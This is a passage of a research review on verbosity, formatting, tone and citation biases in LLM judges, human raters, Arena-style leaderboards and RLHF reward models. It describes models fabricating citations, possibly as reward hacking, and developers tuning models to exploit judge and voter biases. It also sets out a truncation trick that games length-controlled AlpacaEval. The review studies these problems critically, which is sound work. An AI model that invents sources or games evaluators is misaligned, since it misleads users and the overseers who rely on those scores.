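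An AI judge that favours long answers may only be copying people. In *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*, Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023) tried to distinguish this from a bias of the judge's own. They first had one small model write 100 answers to each of three creative prompts, such as a travel blog post about Hawaii, and asked GPT-4 to compare pairs of them. When the lengths differed enough, GPT-4 almost always chose the longer answer. Saito and colleagues note that the longer answers may have been better, since they had no independent measure of quality.

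They then compared GPT-4's choices with those that people had made in Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data. GPT-4 usually agreed with people who had chosen the longer answer, and much less often with people who had chosen the shorter one. Their measure of verbosity bias is the difference between the two rates of disagreement:

$$P(\text{judge disagrees} \mid \text{person chose shorter}) - P(\text{judge disagrees} \mid \text{person chose longer})$$

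A judge that always picks the longer answer scores 1, and one that disagrees equally often with choices for longer and shorter answers scores 0. GPT-4 scored 0.328 and the older GPT-3.5 scored 0.428. For example, if GPT-4 disagreed with 20% of the choices for longer answers, it would have disagreed with about 53% of the choices for shorter ones.

The measure treats human choices as correct, so a judge that copied people's bias exactly would score 0. It can also make a good judge look biased, because the dataset has only one human verdict per pair and some of those verdicts are careless. Suppose most people would choose the longer answer in 60% of pairs, the judge always sides with the majority, and 20% of the recorded choices go against the majority at random. The judge then disagrees with 27% of the choices for shorter answers but only 14% of those for longer ones, and scores 0.13 without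 any bias of its own. Some of GPT-4's 0.328 may be an artefact of this kind, though explaining all of it would require much noisier verdicts or a much stronger human preference for length.

The effect of length also depends on the task. Saito and colleagues cite an earlier study in which GPT-4 gave shorter news summaries higher grades for faithfulness and coverage, though the pattern was clear only when it graded the summaries one at a time.

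### Length or information

Longer answers usually contain more information, so a judge could favour them without caring about length itself. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Rethinking LLM-based Preference Evaluation* that the perceived quality of an answer is proportional to the product of its desirability and its information mass. Desirability covers qualities that don't depend on length, such as correctness, consistency and a lack of toxicity. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, which tends to grow with length. They measured it by conditional entropy, roughly how unpredictable the text is given the question.

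Hu and colleagues had GPT-4 answer the AlpacaEval prompts under various instructions and then compare the results with its ordinary answers. The answers usually lost when GPT-4 was told to be illogical, biased or toxic, even at a similar length. They also usually lost when it was told to fill them with general information and digressions. When the researchers pasted the same answer three times in a row, it won only 12.7% of comparisons. GPT-4 evidently wasn't rewarding length alone. It also hadn't favored the padded lists in the MT-Bench experiment.

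Hu and colleagues then wrote a prompt that told the model to "delve deeply into the core of the topic" and give a detailed, relevant and logical answer. The prompt raised GPT-4's win rate against its own ordinary answers from 50%, the value for two identical models, to 70.2%. It also raised GPT-3.5's win rate against GPT-4 from 15.5% to 29.9%. A developer could have gained about 20 points on a prominent benchmark without training the model.

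That gain would be a pure distortion if people disagreed with GPT-4, so Hu and colleagues asked ten researchers and technology workers to judge the same answers. They also ran a version of the comparison with both answers in the same 200-word length range. The table gives the share of comparisons each kind of answer won.

| Answer by GPT-4 | GPT-4's verdict, ordinary opponent | People's verdict, ordinary opponent | GPT-4's verdict, similar length | People's verdict, similar length |
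|---|---|---|---|---|
| Told to be concise | 16.0% | 10.8% | 28.4% | 29.6% |
| Told to be detailed | 65.8% | 61.6% | 57.8% | 58.9% |
| Given the special prompt | 70.2% | 66.7% | 55.4% | 56.0% |
| Pasted three times | 12.7% | 0.9% | 8.7% | 0.7% |

People chose the longer answers nearly as often as GPT-4 did, and the concise ones even less often. This supports the view that people want fuller answers, at least when they compare two answers side by side and don't have to use either. The clearest difference was that GPT-4 chose the repeated text about one time in eight, while people almost never did.

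Against answers of similar length, the special prompt's lead with human judges fell from 16.7 points above an even split to 6.0, so most of its advantage disappeared along with the difference in length. As with the attorneys who compared legal work, this doesn't show that the advantage was illusory. But the instructions to be relevant and logical seem to have added little, since the plain request for detail did slightly better under the same conditions.

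The preference for length also had a limit. Hu and colleagues asked GPT-4 for answers in five length ranges and compared them with its ordinary answers, which averaged 364 words. Answers averaging 146 words won 21% of the time, and those averaging 355 words won 47%. The rate rose to 63% at 541 words and 71% at 708 words, then fell to 67% at 913 words, which a fixed bonus per word wouldn't produce.

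The theory of information mass is less convincing than the experiments. Entropy can't distinguish a surprising truth from a surprising falsehood, and it rose by only about a quarter as the average length increased sixfold. The experiments show that both content and amount affect the verdict, but not that the two multiply. GPT-4 was also judging its own writing in nearly every comparison. The judge was a November 2023 version, and newer judges differ widely in how they treat length, so the 70% figure is also out of date.

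### Assertive answers and missed errors

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked one group of paid raters to score answers from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important, and a different group to check the same answers for ten types of error. Refusing to answer lowered the overall score most. Factual errors and misrepresentations of the user's request lowered it much less, which suggests that a single score can hide serious faults.

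The checkers had trouble with facts in particular. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, they reached 0.94 on whether an answer was a refusal but only 0.64 on whether it contained a factual error. Hosking and colleagues also mixed in answers that belonged to different questions. These should have lost marks only for relevance, but the checkers also marked them as less factual, despite instructions to judge facts regardless of the question. A bad overall impression seems to have affected their judgment of details.

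For the controlled test, Hosking and colleagues had models write answers under hidden instructions to sound authoritative or to sound cautious and uncertain. Raters then looked for factual errors, with instructions to check claims on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers checked a sample of the answers themselves. After setting aside refusals, they compared the results:

| Instruction to the model | Answers with factual errors, according to raters | Answers with factual errors, according to the researchers |
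|---|---|---|
| Sound cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Sound authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The raters ranked the styles for errors in the opposite order to the researchers, finding the fewest in the authoritative answers, where the researchers found the most. The researchers checked only about 60 answers per style, so the apparent rise in true errors from 12.5% to 24.6% could be chance. The raters' failure to spot most errors in the authoritative answers is much harder to dismiss. However, the researchers knew what they were testing, and they acknowledge that their labels weren't strictly unbiased.

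This result favours the explanation that raters reward what is easy to see. They could notice a confident tone immediately, but checking a claim meant consulting another source. Confidence would still be useful evidence if models sounded sure only when they had good reason. However, *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models* (2024) found almost no correlation (0.064) between how assertive an explanation sounded and the model's internal certainty.

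Hosking and colleagues also plotted overall scores against length. Raters preferred longer answers until repetition became a problem. GPT-4 showed a similar pattern in the experiment by Hu and colleagues. Hosking's raters found more factual errors in very short and very long answers than in medium-length ones. The answers came from early models such as Falcon 40B and Llama 2. Current models make different mistakes, but the difficulty of checking a confident claim comes from the rater's own limits.

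### Requests for citations and invented sources

An invented source looks as good as a real one to a rater who doesn't check. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) asked whether training encourages models to invent sources. Naboulsi registered the hypotheses and analysis plan before querying any model, which makes it harder to present a chance finding as a prediction. The study used 900 questions, divided equally among US federal case law, academic research and medicine. In each field, 100 concerned well-known works, 100 concerned real but rarely cited works, and 100 had no correct citation.

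Twelve checkpoints, or saved versions of a model, answered every question. They came from three families of open models. Each family included a base model, which has only learned to continue text, and three stages of post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant. Each checkpoint saw every question in four forms:

- the question alone
- with a request for at least two academic citations
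- with a request for a long answer and no mention of sources
- with a note that admitting uncertainty is better than citing wrongly

Naboulsi checked the citations against databases and used an LLM judge with web search for those left unresolved. An answer counted as fabricated if it contained at least one fabricated citation.

Asking for citations raised the rate of fabricated answers in post-trained checkpoints by 39.5 percentage points, from 34.2% to 73.7%. In base models it lowered the rate by 8.3 points, from 9.0% to 0.8%. The difference between the two changes (the interaction) is 47.8 points. Base models mostly stopped citing anything, so their lower rate doesn't mean they were more careful.

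Naboulsi later added three checkpoints, including a fourth base model, Qwen2.5-72B, whose fabrication rate rose from 47.8% to 71.7% when the prompt asked for citations. With all fifteen checkpoints, the interaction was 41.5 points, while the rise in post-trained checkpoints was almost unchanged at 39.8. The rise after post-training therefore holds up, but the fall in base models depends on which ones the study includes.

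Asking for citations could increase fabrication simply by making answers longer, so one version of the question asked only for length. Among post-trained checkpoints in the original twelve, 45.5% of answers to that version contained fabrication, compared with 73.9% when the question asked for citations. Length explains some of the rise but not most of it.

But this control doesn't hold the number of citations constant. Answers contained about 1.5 citations on average when the prompt asked for them and 1.0 when it asked only for length, and each citation is another chance to include a false one. When Naboulsi adjusted for the number of citations in the fifteen-checkpoint data, the odds ratio for the interaction fell from 6.75 to 2.28, where 1 would mean no effect. Much of the effect therefore comes from including more citations. The adjustment can't give an exact share, because the request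 causes the extra citations.

The rates are less certain than the direction of the effect. In a check of 150 citations that Naboulsi labelled by hand, the verification procedure caught 78% of those labelled fabricated, and 78% of the citations it flagged had that label. No second person labelled the sample. The procedure as originally registered accepted every citation that the databases appeared to confirm, and under it the interaction was 33.5 points. Naboulsi rechecked those citations after a hand check found that only 12 of 20 were correct.

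### The prediction that failed

Naboulsi's registered prediction about training was that fabrication would increase most on questions about rarely cited papers if training rewarded the appearance of sourcing. A model is unlikely to remember such papers, so an honest answer would often be that it doesn't know. Fabrication on these questions rose from 4.8% in base models to 56.7% at the final stage. Contrary to the prediction, it rose about as steeply on questions about well-known works.

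The study had only a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the predicted size with twelve checkpoints, and an 83% chance with fifteen. With fifteen, the estimated effect was slightly in the opposite direction. Naboulsi counts this as evidence against the prediction, although the power was still below target under the stricter threshold for testing several hypotheses.

The timing also makes it harder to attribute the rise in fabrication to reward. Most of the rise had happened by the end of supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers and no reward is involved. The odds of fabrication were about 10 times the base model's after that stage and 17 times after preference training, and they didn't rise further in the last stage. The examples may have taught the models to cite freely, perhaps because the people or models that wrote them had learned to please raters.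 But reward would then have had a less direct effect than if the models had discovered in training that citations earn it.

Naboulsi also tested whether an evaluator that does not check sources would favour the models that fabricate more. The evaluator was a simple preference model whose only inputs were the number of citations, their format and how plausible the author and journal names looked. After training on answers from one group of models, it preferred the post-trained model's answer to the base model's in 86% of pairs from a different model family.

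When Naboulsi compared only pairs with equal numbers of citations, the preference fell to about 52%. The paper concludes that the evaluator rewarded quantity and that plausible formatting added almost nothing. The conclusion about formatting is weaker than it seems, since 856 of the 904 pairs with equal counts were ties, presumably because neither answer cited anything in most of them. Among the 48 pairs with a winner, the post-trained answer won 38. Plausible formatting may well have mattered, but there were too few pairs with a winner to show it.

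The 86% also doesn't measure human taste or any reward model that a developer has used. The evaluator learned from 14,400 answers, half of them from post-trained models, and not from raters' choices. The result shows that a reward for counting sources could favour the models that invent more of them, but not that such a reward produced those models.

Naboulsi answers the question in the title with "possibly, but not proven". Instruction-following could explain the main result, since a model told to provide two citations, with no means of looking them up, may invent them to comply. The study also tested only open models, of 8 to 72 billion parameters. To show that a reward causes fabrication, researchers would have to change the reward during training and see whether the fabrication rate changes.

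## What votes on public leaderboards show

Leaderboards provide millions of votes on models that companies were competing to improve, which audits and controlled tests lack. By April 2025, visitors to Chatbot Arena had cast more than three million votes, according to LMArena (now Arena), the company that ran the site. Voters don't record why they preferred an answer, so leaderboard operators use regression to estimate how models would rank if their answers had the same length or formatting.

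### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

AlpacaEval ranks models without human votes. The judge, GPT-4 Turbo, compares a model's answer to each prompt with its own baseline answer and gives the probability that it prefers the model's. The model's win rate is the average of these probabilities over all prompts, so GPT-4 Turbo itself scores 50%.

*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) explains that the benchmark's designers didn't correct for length at first because people in the data they examined preferred longer answers, much as the AI judge did. Length became a problem once developers treated AlpacaEval as a leaderboard, since models could exploit the judge's bias in ways that probably wouldn't have worked on people.

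Dubois and colleagues measured how much a model could gain from one extra prompt sentence that asked for either as much detail as possible or the shortest answer with all the necessary information. The table gives the original win rates and the length-controlled ones they proposed instead.

| Model | Concise: original | Concise: controlled | Ordinary: original | Ordinary: controlled | Detailed: original | Detailed: controlled |
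|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9% | 41.9% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 64.3% | 51.6% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4% | 21.6% | 15.8% | 30.2% | 23.2% | 33.8% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% | 18.2% | 15.7% | 25.3% | 24.4% | 30.3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4% | 15.8% | 9.2% | 19.3% | 12.8% | 22.0% |

Claude 2.1 ordinarily tied with the 2023 version of GPT-4, but asking it for detail put it almost nine points ahead. Controlling for length greatly reduced the changes in GPT-4 Turbo's score, but it worked less well for Claude 2.1, which still gained five points when asked for detail.

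The correction starts with a regression that predicts the judge's verdicts:

$$P(\text{model wins}) = \sigma\left(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi_m \tanh\left(\frac{\ell_m - \ell_b}{s}\right) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\right)$$

Here *σ* is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The *θ* terms are the general strengths of the model and the baseline, *ℓ* is the length of each answer, and *s* is the standard deviation of the difference in length. The last term accounts for the difficulty of the prompt. The tanh function levels off, so an answer that is three standard deviations longer than the baseline's gets hardly more credit than an answer that is two standard deviations longer.

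After fitting the regression, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero and recalculate the win rate. Suppose a terse model has a strength term of −0.4 and a length term of −0.6 on a prompt of average difficulty. Its predicted win rate is 27% with the length term and 40% without it. Claude 3 Opus, whose answers were about a third shorter than the baseline's, rose similarly, from 29.0% to 40.4%. The June 2023 GPT-4 gained 20 places. Open models trained with RLHF lost the most, which fits the suspicion that their developers had exploited the judge's bias toward longer answers.

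The correction also created a new way to cheat. A developer could cut a model's bad answers to a few characters and leave the good ones at full length. The regression would then attribute the losses to brevity and predict many more wins at equal length. When Dubois and colleagues did this to GPT-4's answers, the win rate was 3.7% under the original method and 25.9% under the simplest length-controlled one. They added a penalty to reduce the regression's reliance on length, which lowered the figure to 12.2%, still more than three times the original.

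"Length-Controlled AlpacaEval" tested its length-controlled ranking against Chatbot Arena's. Length control raised the rank correlation from 0.94 to 0.98 for the 38 models on both lists, and the typical disagreement fell from about four places to about two. The improvement could still be chance (*p* = 0.07). Arena didn't correct its ranking for style at the time, so the ranking included any preference its voters had for longer answers. If the improvement is real, the old AlpacaEval rewarded length more than those voters did, but this doesn't show that the voters were right.

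### How Arena corrects for style

Arena's basic ranking comes from a Bradley–Terry regression that gives each language model one strength score. In August 2024 people were asking why the small model GPT-4o-mini ranked so high and Claude so low. LMSYS, the research group that then ran the site, responded in *Does style matter?* by adding four style features to the regression: length in tokens and the numbers of headers, bold passages and lists.

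$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\left(\beta_A - \beta_B + \sum_s \gamma_s z_s\right), \qquad z_s = \text{normalize}\left(\frac{f_{s,A} - f_{s,B}}{f_{s,A} + f_{s,B}}\right)$$

The *β* terms are the models' strengths, *f* is the amount of feature *s* in each answer, and *γ* is the weight voters appear to give that feature. Dividing by the sum makes the difference proportional, so a 20-token gap counts for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520. The style-controlled ranking uses only the *β* terms.

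| Features in the regression | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length and formatting | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

A length coefficient of 0.249 means that when two models are equally strong, an answer one standardized unit longer than the other should win about 56% of the time. The same calculation for lists gives less than 51%. A model whose answers were one unit longer in every comparison would gain about 43 points on Arena's scale. Only 45 points separated the first model from the fourth in an unadjusted ranking of votes in LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, which used data released in July 2025.

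Lists seem much more important when length is left out of the regression, because longer answers tend to contain more lists. Useful detail, or anything else that makes answers both longer and more appealing, could inflate the coefficient for length in the same way.

The correction moved some models a long way.

| Model | Uncorrected rank | Length controlled | Formatting controlled | Both controlled |
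|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest version) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Controlling for length alone raised Claude 3 Opus two places, while controlling for formatting alone raised it eight, so its plain formatting seems to have lowered its rank more than its brevity did. On harder prompts, Grok-2-mini fell from 5th to 13th and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 2nd to a tie for 1st. Models can share a rank when the votes don't clearly separate them.

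### Tone, emojis and later votes

Features other than length and formatting can also make an answer more appealing. In April 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added the number of emojis and the tone of the answer to the regression. A Gemini model sorted answers into five tones, from very negative to very positive. With the extra controls, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick fell, while Claude 3.7 rose.

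Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Neutral answers lost to every tone except negative. Very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, which LMArena attributes to prompts such as "Roast me", where the visitor wants a rude answer. Tone is therefore partly a matter of following the request, which a regression that treats all negative answers alike would miss. LMArena planned to extend sentiment control to every category of the leaderboard, but the style-control data it released with 140,000 conversations that July still consisted of token and formatting counts.

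LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, which accompanied that release, describes the style coefficients as fairly stable over time. Andy Liu (2026), in *chatbot arena analysis*, used the same conversations to test how well style alone predicts the winner. Liu's model used 11 features, including word count, bold text and hedging, and ignored the answers' content and the models' names. Given a random winning answer and a random losing answer, it ranked the winner higher 65.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Word count was the best predictor, while a score for flattery had no predictive value.

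Better models may write longer answers, so Liu repeated the test on pairs of models whose overall win rates were within five percentage points of each other. The figure fell to 58.5%, and the coefficient for word count fell by 76%. The predictor does only slightly better than guessing, so Liu's conclusion that the top of the leaderboard has become "a beauty pageant" is too strong.

The drop in the coefficient is also hard to interpret because Liu matched the models by win rate, which already includes any benefit from length. If a wordy model and a terse one win equally often, and voters do reward length, the terse one must be better in some other respect. That advantage makes the effect of length look smaller than it is.

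### Votes on answers with citations

In March 2025, Arena opened a separate section for chatbots that search the web. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) analyses the section's first seven weeks, when visitors from 136 countries cast 12,652 votes on 13 models. It uses the same kind of regression as LMSYS, with citations among the features.

| Feature | Coefficient | Predicted win rate for one more unit |
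|---|---|---|
| Length, all questions | 0.334 | 58% |
| Length, factual lookups | 0.156 | 54% |
| Number of citations | 0.209 | 55% |
| Citations that support the claim | 0.285 | 57% |
| Citations irrelevant to the claim | 0.273 | 57% |

The win rates assume two models of equal strength whose answers differ only in the feature being measured. On factual lookups, such as a request for a date, length mattered less than half as much as it did overall. Voters seem to have wanted shorter answers when a short answer was enough.

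The last two rows are more troubling, because an irrelevant citation helped almost as much as a supporting one. For these rows, Miroyan and colleagues had a language model split about 800 conversations into claims, read the page cited for each claim and decide whether it supported the claim, contradicted it or was irrelevant. Contradicting citations had no clear effect. Some of the irrelevant citations led to pages on a related topic, and others accompanied claims that went slightly beyond what the page said. A voter would have to open the page and read it closely to notice either problem.

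This is the best evidence from real users that people reward citations without checking them, but a language model assigned the labels, and Miroyan and colleagues describe their analysis as "purely correlational". Answers that make more claims also have room for more citations of both kinds, so part of each coefficient may reflect how much information the answer contains.

With the number of citations held constant, voters also tended to favour answers that cited technology sites (0.073), community blogs (0.061) and social media (0.057), and to reject those that cited Wikipedia (−0.071). They may have rejected the Wikipedia answers for reasons other than reliability. In the rejected answers that Miroyan and colleagues read, the Wikipedia articles were often too broad for the question, or out of date for a question about current events.

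Miroyan and colleagues also tested whether web search helps when voters can't see citations. They entered Gemini 2.5 Pro in Arena's ordinary text section, with and without search, and hid the citations. Over 544 comparisons, the version with search won 143, lost 156 and tied 245, so there was no clear difference overall. On factual lookups, however, voters preferred the version with search. Search improved those answers even without visible links, so some of the preference for cited answers in the search section may be a preference for better answers. The experiment had no version with visible citations, so it doesn't measure how much the links add by themselves.

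Miroyan and colleagues also checked whether visitors were voting at random. Three experts judged 100 of the comparisons and agreed with the visitors 68% of the time when ties were excluded, compared with 50% for random votes. If experts and visitors applied the same standard and made independent mistakes, they would agree this often if each picked the better answer 80% of the time. But they could also agree because the same long list of references impressed them both.

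### Scale's Showdown

Arena's voters are anonymous, so its critics can blame the results on careless visitors. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a leaderboard with a more restricted group of voters. Scale, which supplies training data to AI developers, runs a chat application for registered users, who can have only one account each, and occasionally asks them to compare two answers mid-conversation. Nearly 89% had attended or were attending college, and the median age was 31.

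Voters also favoured long answers. Answers 2,000 tokens (about 1,500 words) shorter than their rivals won 20% of the time, and those 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. That leaves about 13% for ties, so the longer answer won roughly three-quarters of the comparisons that had a winner. These figures don't account for which models wrote the answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote some of the longest, and the Pro version ranked first before any correction.

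Scale AI's regression includes length, formatting and the time each answer took to load. Controlling for all three moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from first to fourth and GPT-5 Chat from second to first. OpenAI's o3, which often returned plain text, rose from ninth to fifth when the regression controlled only for formatting, but ranked ninth again with all three controls.

Users also tended to prefer answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that users saw a longer wait as a sign of deeper thought. If so, they had started to reward a sign of effort that isn't part of the answer. The company acknowledges that something else could explain the correlation. Slower models may be better on some questions, and thinking versions of Claude did beat the ordinary versions on difficult prompts.

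The results make it hard to attribute the preference for longer answers to a lack of education, though Scale AI didn't report whether more educated users were less swayed by length. Education also gave these users no reason to check the answers, since most questions were conversational and about 60% of the participants made three comparisons or fewer. Expertise doesn't help people judge answers outside their field, such as when a lawyer asks a chatbot for a recipe.

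### The Llama 4 Maverick episode

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model that anyone could download, and used Arena to advertise it. Meta's announcement, which the software developer Simon Willison reproduces in *llama 4*, cited "an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena". That score ranked second, behind Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The version Meta released was different from the experimental one. The difference was easy to miss. Willison treated them as the same model in *Initial impressions of Llama 4* and had to add a correction. Other users noticed that the public version didn't perform as the ranking had led them to expect.

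Meta's conduct was misleading but didn't clearly break a rule. Heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* acknowledges that Arena didn't specifically forbid customized models and that Meta had put "Experimental" in the model's name. But there was no notice that the score didn't apply to the version people could download. Meta told the press that it was testing various versions and that this one was optimized for chat. Its head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, denied a separate accusation that the company had trained its models on test questions, and blamed uneven quality on early problems with the services that hosted them.

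On 8 April LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental model's comparisons. In a statement that Willison (2025) reprints, it said Meta should have made clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". It also promised to revise its rules and test the public version.

The published answers from the experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 were consistently longer and more heavily formatted than those of its rivals, with frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). With style control on, the experimental version fell from second to fifth. By 12 April the public version was listed separately on the leaderboard, in 32nd place.

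Style control therefore moved the experimental version down by three places, although the public version ranked 30 places below it. One reason for this mismatch may be that the controls covered only length and formatting, not the cheerful tone or the emoticons. The customization may also have improved the answers in ways unrelated to style. Ranks also exaggerate the difference, because many models had almost the same score, according to The Decoder.

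This episode supports competition on public measures more than the other three explanations for why richness proxies persist. A large company built a model to win votes, the model wrote long and decorated answers, and the company put the score in its launch announcement. The episode shows what a developer thought would win on Arena. Because the company didn't release that model, the episode doesn't show that Arena made the Llama that people downloaded any wordier.

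Arena has since closed this gap. Its *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* requires a company that wants a public score for a model before its full release to confirm in writing that it will release the identical model. If the two differ, Arena removes the score. Companies can still test several unreleased variants under code names, and Arena gives them the results and some of the conversations. A company that tests ten variants and releases the most popular one is doing best-of-*n* with whole models. Arena treats the winner's score as preliminary until enough new votes come in, which protects against a lucky result, but a variant can still win because voters liked its style.

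### Whether style control removes an error

Whether it is a mistake for voters to prefer longer answers depends partly on what the leaderboard is for. If it is meant to predict which chatbot people will choose, its scores should reflect style. LMSYS wrote that, for human preference, "it's not just what you say, but how you say it". Miroyan and colleagues likewise treat a vote as a record of which answer suited the user, not as proof that the answer was correct, since only the user knows what they wanted.

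The same votes can support a favourable or an unfavourable reading. In a post for Arena's own site, King, Miroyan and Wu write that longer answers feel more thorough and that citations make an answer feel credible "even if users don't click the links". They present this as a guide to what makes search tools useful and don't treat unearned confidence as a problem. In the research paper, they and their co-authors do treat it as one, and warn that users may be responding to the mere presence of citations.

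There is good evidence that voters' preference for longer answers is at least partly sensible. Voters on Search Arena cared less about length when they wanted a single fact. In experiments by Hu and colleagues, people almost never preferred an answer that repeated the same text three times, so they were responding to the amount of information and not only to the number of words.

The argument that voters are making an error rests on features that can't have helped them. A citation to an irrelevant page doesn't support the claim next to it, yet it earned nearly as many votes as one that did. A slow answer is no more useful than the same answer delivered quickly. Voters also bear little of the burden of a long answer, because they can vote after skimming both answers and never have to act on either. Surge AI, a data-labeling company, has criticized Arena for relying on unpaid votes.

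Style control can't fully separate the effect of length from the effect of quality, because the regression includes no direct measure of quality. Suppose that model A usually writes twice as much as model B, and that on some questions the difference is even larger. If A wins more often on those questions, the regression attributes the extra wins to length, even though A's longer answers may have contained more useful material. LMSYS gives the example of a worked explanation for a reasoning problem, which makes an answer both longer and more likely to be right. Controlling for length also removes the credit for the explanation.

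Style control deducts the same 43 points from a model whose answers are one unit longer than its rivals', whether the extra length is reasoning or padding. The deduction is also the same for all kinds of question, although Search Arena's results suggest it should be smaller for factual lookups. If longer answers tend to be better, style control penalizes models for writing good ones. It can also correct too little, because it adjusts only for features that someone has added to the regression, as the experimental Maverick's emoticons showed.

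AlpacaEval's correction has a similar weakness. It estimates how a terse model would do at the baseline's length, but the model might have nothing worthwhile to add. Asking models for more detail gives a rough check on these estimates. Claude 2.1's length-controlled win rate was 25.3%, and its uncorrected win rate rose close to that, to 24.4%, when it wrote more. GPT-3.5 Turbo's length-controlled rate was 19.3%, but asking for more detail raised its uncorrected rate only to 12.8%. The comparison is imperfect because the more detailed answers may not match the baseline's length. Still, it suggests that the correction can give a weak model credit for better long answers than it can write.

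The main limitation of Arena's analysis is that it is "still observational", as LMSYS put it in 2024, when it said it hoped to run randomized trials of length and formatting. The post on sentiment control repeated the caveat eight months later. Such a trial would show some visitors the full answer and others a version without the extra formatting or padding, so that chance rather than the model determined the style. No such trial appears in Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, which covers changes in method from July 2025 to late October 2026.

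Until someone runs such a trial, style control works best as a test of how far a model's position depends on its style. Grok-2-mini's fall from 6th to 18th under style control shows that its popularity was closely tied to long, formatted answers, but the votes can't show which rank it deserved.

### How Arena treats style in late 2026

Arena still uses style control. In September 2026, its *FAQ* described the ranking as a Bradley–Terry model with additional features for style. Arena's public dataset includes the text, vision, search and document leaderboards both with and without style control, but only one version of the web development, image and video leaderboards.

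Arena's search and text leaderboards treat style differently by default. In August 2025 Arena switched the search leaderboard back to the ordinary Bradley–Terry model, which doesn't correct for style, because style had different effects there. Arena said it would study those effects, but more than a year later its changelog didn't list a replacement. Search is the one leaderboard where votes have been shown to reward irrelevant citations. The main text ranking appears to be style-controlled. In *Text style control is out of sync*, a user called andreferretti pointed out that a model in the site's top ten was missing from the style-controlled table, and an Arena staff member treated the mismatch as a fault and updated the table.

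Arena now corrects for other influences in the same way. Since May 2026 it has counted votes from ordinary chats, which it converts into comparisons. These votes favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the one that wrote the earlier part of the conversation, so Arena added a feature for each bias to the regression. These corrections are easier to defend than style control, since being on the left doesn't make an answer more useful.

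Some of its newer rankings rely less on votes. Agent Arena, which opened in June 2026, ranks models that use tools to carry out tasks. Its signals include whether people download the resulting files, try again or express disapproval. The Alignment Index followed in October and counts failures such as unauthorized actions and false claims to have finished a task. An agent can't improve these measures just by adding headings to its answer.

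Arena's original score for steerability measured whether a model fixed a mistake after a user corrected it, so a model that made more mistakes had more chances to score, and one that made none got no credit. A score for recovering from command-line errors had the same flaw. Arena replaced both in the autumn of 2026, within five months of the leaderboard's launch.

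## Training runs with learned reward models and answer checkers

Votes and audits deal with existing answers. In a training run, researchers can watch a policy's answers change and replace one part of the process, such as the reward, to find out what makes the answers longer.

### How much of the reward came from length

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on three sets of preferences and used them to train policies with proximal policy optimization (PPO), the usual RLHF algorithm at the time. The policies started from 7-billion-parameter Llama models already trained by imitation to follow instructions.

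| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the preferences | Human raters | Upvotes on Stack Exchange | A model told to write good and bad replies |
| Pairs in which the longer answer won | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between length and reward | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Mean tokens before and after training | 100, 230 | 203, 257 | 59, 94 |
| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

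For the last row, Singhal and colleagues sorted answers into 20-token bins and measured how much the reward rose within each bin. On WebGPT, the average reward rose by 0.82 overall but by only 0.02 among answers of similar length. The 0.02 figure is based on few answers, because the trained policy rarely wrote answers as short as the original model's. With a stronger penalty for drifting from the original model, which held answers to about 120 tokens, the rise within bins was 15% of the total rise. The Stack answers were close to the length limit from the start, so that policy had less room to earn reward by lengthening them.

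The researchers then replaced the reward model with a formula that ignores what an answer says:

$$R(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{length}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

The reward is highest when the answer matches a target length *L*, which was 156 tokens for WebGPT. Language models simulating human raters compared the resulting answers with the original model's. The table gives win rates, with mean token counts in brackets.

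| Answers from | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy trained on the learned reward | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| Policy trained on length alone | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| Longest of eight original answers | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

With 500 prompts per task, the margin of error is about 4 points, so the test can't distinguish the learned reward from the formula. The simulated raters may have favored longer answers, but that can't fully explain the results, because on WebGPT and RLCD the longest of eight answers from the original model was longer than the length-trained policy's answer and did worse. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty for drift discouraged repetition and rambling, so the policy lengthened its answers by describing things more fully. When they removed the penalty, the win rates fell to 53% on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD,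 even though the answers got longer. The experiment reflects badly on the reward models, which added almost nothing to a length target, but it doesn't show that the improvement over the original model was fake.

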